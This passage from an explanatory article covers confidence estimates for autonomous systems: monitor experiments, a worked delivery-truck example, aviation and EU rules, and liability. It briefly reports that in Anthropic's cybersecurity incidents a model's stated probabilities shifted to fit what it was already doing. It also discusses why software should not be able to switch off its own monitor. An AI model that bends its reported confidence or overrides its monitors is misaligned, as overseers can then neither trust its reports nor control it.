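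The method was tested in two simulations. In the first, an underpowered car had to build up enough speed to climb a hill within 110 steps, and the hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. In the second, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a 33 percent chance that a fin would jam. In both, one monitor checked whether the system's state was within the region the proof covered, and another checked whether recent observations fitted the model. The table shows how well each value predicted safety. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

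| Source of the value | Ranking, car | Calibration error, car | Ranking, vehicle | Calibration error, vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 28.5% | 0.80 | 11.1% |
| Model monitor alone | 0.67 | 24.1% | 0.66 | 23.9% |
| Both, multiplied | 0.78 | 12.9% | 0.82 | 10.7% |
| Both, logistic regression | 0.76 | 12.9% | 0.83 | 7.9% |
| Both, Bayesian method | 0.76 | 32.8% | 0.92 | 14.0% |

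Multiplying the two monitors' values predicted safety better than either monitor alone. It also lets separate teams build their monitors independently, whereas logistic regression and the Bayesian method need data from both monitors together. The multiplied value had a calibration error of 12.9 percent for safety, which is within the theoretical limit of about 27 percent. The limit is that high because the car still reached the top in 18 percent of cases where an assumption had failed, and the multiplied value had a calibration error of 8.7 percent for the assumptions.

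But errors of 11 to 13 percentage points are too large for a final decision about safety. In the worst confidence range, the multiplied value overstated safety by about 18 points in both tests. When Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily, the overstatement disappeared for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed for the car, and the underwater vehicle's calibration error rose to 31 percent. They suggest using the confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision, which leaves a role for a backup controller.

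### One delivery under a combined scheme

The doughnut truck could use all these methods on a single run. People set the standard (arrive within ten steps without being caught), the penalties (1 for asking the dispatcher and 20 for a failure) and a hard limit (never cross the bridge while the dam is releasing water). The penalties give a confidence threshold of 0.95.

Before departure, the truck simulates the run, and 98 percent of the simulations meet the standard. The simulations assume that the map is current and the roadside sensors are working. Monitors estimate a 0.99 probability that each assumption holds. If any broken assumption counts as a failure, the estimated probability of meeting the standard is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.96, just above the threshold.

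| Event | Computed confidence | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | 0.96 | Cost threshold | The truck sets off |
| A roadside sensor stops reporting | 0.78 | Cost threshold | The truck asks, and the dispatcher chooses a route over the bridge, where the sensors work |
| The dam starts releasing water | 0.97 | Hard limit | The truck takes another road |
| The camera misses a fallen tree | 0.96 | Independent braking monitor | The truck stops just short of the tree |

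The delivery fails because the tree blocks the road, but nothing is damaged. The log should still count it as a failure at 0.96 confidence, because that value was a forecast of delivery, not safety.

The braking monitor helps only because it uses its own laser scanner instead of the camera. The main software also shouldn't be able to switch the monitor off or change the limit. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, a model's stated probabilities shifted to fit what it was already doing. A truck that could overrule its monitor by reporting high confidence could fail in the same way.

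Every added safeguard can stop a run that would have succeeded. If the braking monitor stops the truck needlessly on one run in 50 and the delivery then fails, no improvement in planning can raise the success rate above 98 percent. Testers therefore have to run the complete system to support a 99 percent delivery claim, even after engineers have verified the backup separately.

### What current rules require

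Most of the relevant texts on aircraft are still guidance or drafts. In September, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities that they should ask applicants for evidence covering normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and for their plans to detect declining performance or changing data after deployment. It also proposes requiring more evidence for systems that people rely on more. An AI tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it does need approval if a safety-related activity relies on that output unchecked. By the same reasoning, a confidence value used only to advise a dispatcher would need less evidence than one used to trigger an aircraft's launch.

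EASA published its first proposed AI specifications, which cover systems that assist people or work with them, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, EASA had not yet responded to them in September, and a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Advanced automation, where nobody may be present, appears so far only in a concept paper that EASA opened for comment in June 2026. Guidance can still become binding on a certification project through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design. EASA has applied its earlier concept papers in this way.

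One objective in the existing guidance comes close to requiring self-assessment. EASA wants systems that converse in natural spoken language to be able to tell users about their capabilities and limitations, because human-like speech can make people too optimistic. A fixed description could meet this objective, so the system wouldn't have to make a new estimate for each flight.

For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 is binding in the countries that apply it. Besides the handover rules, it requires a recorder that logs when the system was on, when it signalled the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Under both, manufacturers must present a structured argument, backed by evidence,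 that the product is safe. They could use either a table or a self-assessment in that argument.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override them and stop them. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy. A single accuracy figure would meet that last duty, but in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, an overall figure of this kind helped pilots less than changing confidence ratings did.

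The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but EU bodies have to take them into account when they write the rules for those sectors. EASA drafted its proposed specifications in response to that part of the Act.

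### Who answers for a wrong value

A truck can't pay damages or lose a licence, so responsibility falls on people and companies under both approaches. With a table, investigators can find out who chose the 0.9 for small maps, what evidence they had and why nobody updated it. If a dispatcher used the table for a kind of map it didn't cover, the dispatcher's employer may be at fault instead.

The truck computed the 0.96 itself this morning, but the result depended on people's earlier choices. The manufacturer chose the formula, trained the model and decided which contexts to test. The delivery company may have left a sensor unrepaired, and a map supplier may have omitted a road closure. To separate these causes, investigators need to repeat the calculation, which requires the truck's inputs, its software version and the random numbers used in the simulations.

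A single failure doesn't show that a confidence value of 0.96 was wrong, since four in every 100 runs with that value should fail. To check the value, investigators have to compare many forecasts with their results. This is easier with a designer's table, which gives many runs the same value, than with values the system computes, which investigators first have to sort into ranges.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, and manufacturers can be liable for defects caused by updates under their control. A manufacturer can therefore still be liable after the truck starts adjusting its own confidence.

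Rules about who is responsible can also distort the confidence values that systems report. If the dispatcher takes the blame for every run approved after a low rating, the manufacturer gains by making the truck report low confidence and ask about nearly everything. Regulators could discourage this by requiring manufacturers to publish how often their systems ask for help and how often they succeed at each confidence level.
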